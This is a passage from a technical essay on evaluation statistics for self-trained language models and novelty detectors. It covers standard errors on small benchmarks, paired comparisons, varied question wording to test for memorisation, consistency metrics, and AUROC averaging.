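where n is the number of problems and k is the number of responses sampled for each. V is the variance of the model's chance of success from one problem to the next. W is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success on a given problem. More responses reduce only the second term. For a model with 50% accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error in percentage points is:

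| How the model reaches 50% | 1 response per problem | 64 responses per problem |
|---|---|---|
| It always solves half the problems and never solves the rest | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Its chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| It has a 50% chance on every problem | 9.1 | 1.1 |

In the top row, a 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%, however many responses the researchers sample. Sharpening makes each problem's outcome more certain, which moves a model closer to the case in that row. Measuring a self-trained model's score precisely therefore requires more problems, and extra samples are a poor substitute. With 500 problems, the top row's standard error would be 2.2 points.

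Testing a model on the same problems before and after training removes some of this noise. If the trained model solves seven of the 30 problems that it used to fail, but fails four that it used to solve, it gains 10 points with a standard error of 10.9. If it solves three more and loses none, the gain is still 10 points but the standard error is 5.5. In Shao and colleagues' experiments on AIME 2025, the useless and weak rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The largest change is equivalent to less than one and a half problems, which is too small to show whether such rewards help on fresh questions.

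This error concerns how well a score predicts performance on other problems, so someone who only wants those 30 problems solved can ignore it. Training runs also add noise, as the OLMo results show, and repeating the runs is the only way to measure it.

### Several versions of each question

Varying a question's wording is another way to check for memorisation, and it doesn't require waiting for new tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, in 136 families of four similar tasks. Given several tries, the models could solve nearly all the prompts. But their answers were substantially inconsistent across repeated tries and small variations in the question, mainly on basic visual perception tasks, where extra thinking time helped little.

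A model that has memorised the answer to a question should do well on the original version and worse when a number in the question is changed so that the answer is different. An improvement from self-training that remains after such changes is less likely to come from recall.

Consistency alone can still mislead, because sharpening also increases it. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Its consistency score, the chance of four correct answers in a row, is 13% for the first and 3% for the second, an average of 8%. After complete sharpening, the model always gets the first right and the second wrong. Its average consistency score rises to 50%, but its average accuracy is still 50%. Researchers should therefore report consistency, average accuracy, and the share of questions the model gets wrong every time. That share is also 50% here,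 and repeated sampling can no longer reveal those errors.

### The same standard for novelty detectors

A novelty detector can fit its test distribution too. If its designers choose the training settings, the score or the threshold by looking at results on textures and house numbers, a high AUROC on those images doesn't show that it will detect a new disease. They should hold out at least one type of novelty from all these decisions, and it should differ in kind from the others, since an ensemble trained to disagree on cups may not disagree on hamsters. Results for each type are more informative than an average, which can hide a type the detector misses completely.

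The familiar inputs matter as much as the novel ones. Photographs with two valid labels, ambiguous questions and difficult calculations all cause disagreement without being novel. The overall AUROC is a weighted average over kinds of familiar input. Suppose 80% of familiar inputs are easy and 20% are hard:

| | Novel against easy | Novel against hard | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
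| After self-training | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The overall figure doesn't change, but the detector can no longer distinguish novel inputs from hard ones. It would even score better on a test set with only easy familiar inputs.

Finally, disagreement has to detect novel inputs better than a single model can, not just better than random guessing. On new classes of photograph, the energy score of one network outperformed disagreement among five. A fair comparison gives the single model the same computing budget as the ensemble, either as a larger network or as more samples. It also helps to compare disagreement on familiar and novel inputs about which the individual members are equally unsure, as Abe and colleagues did for shifted images.
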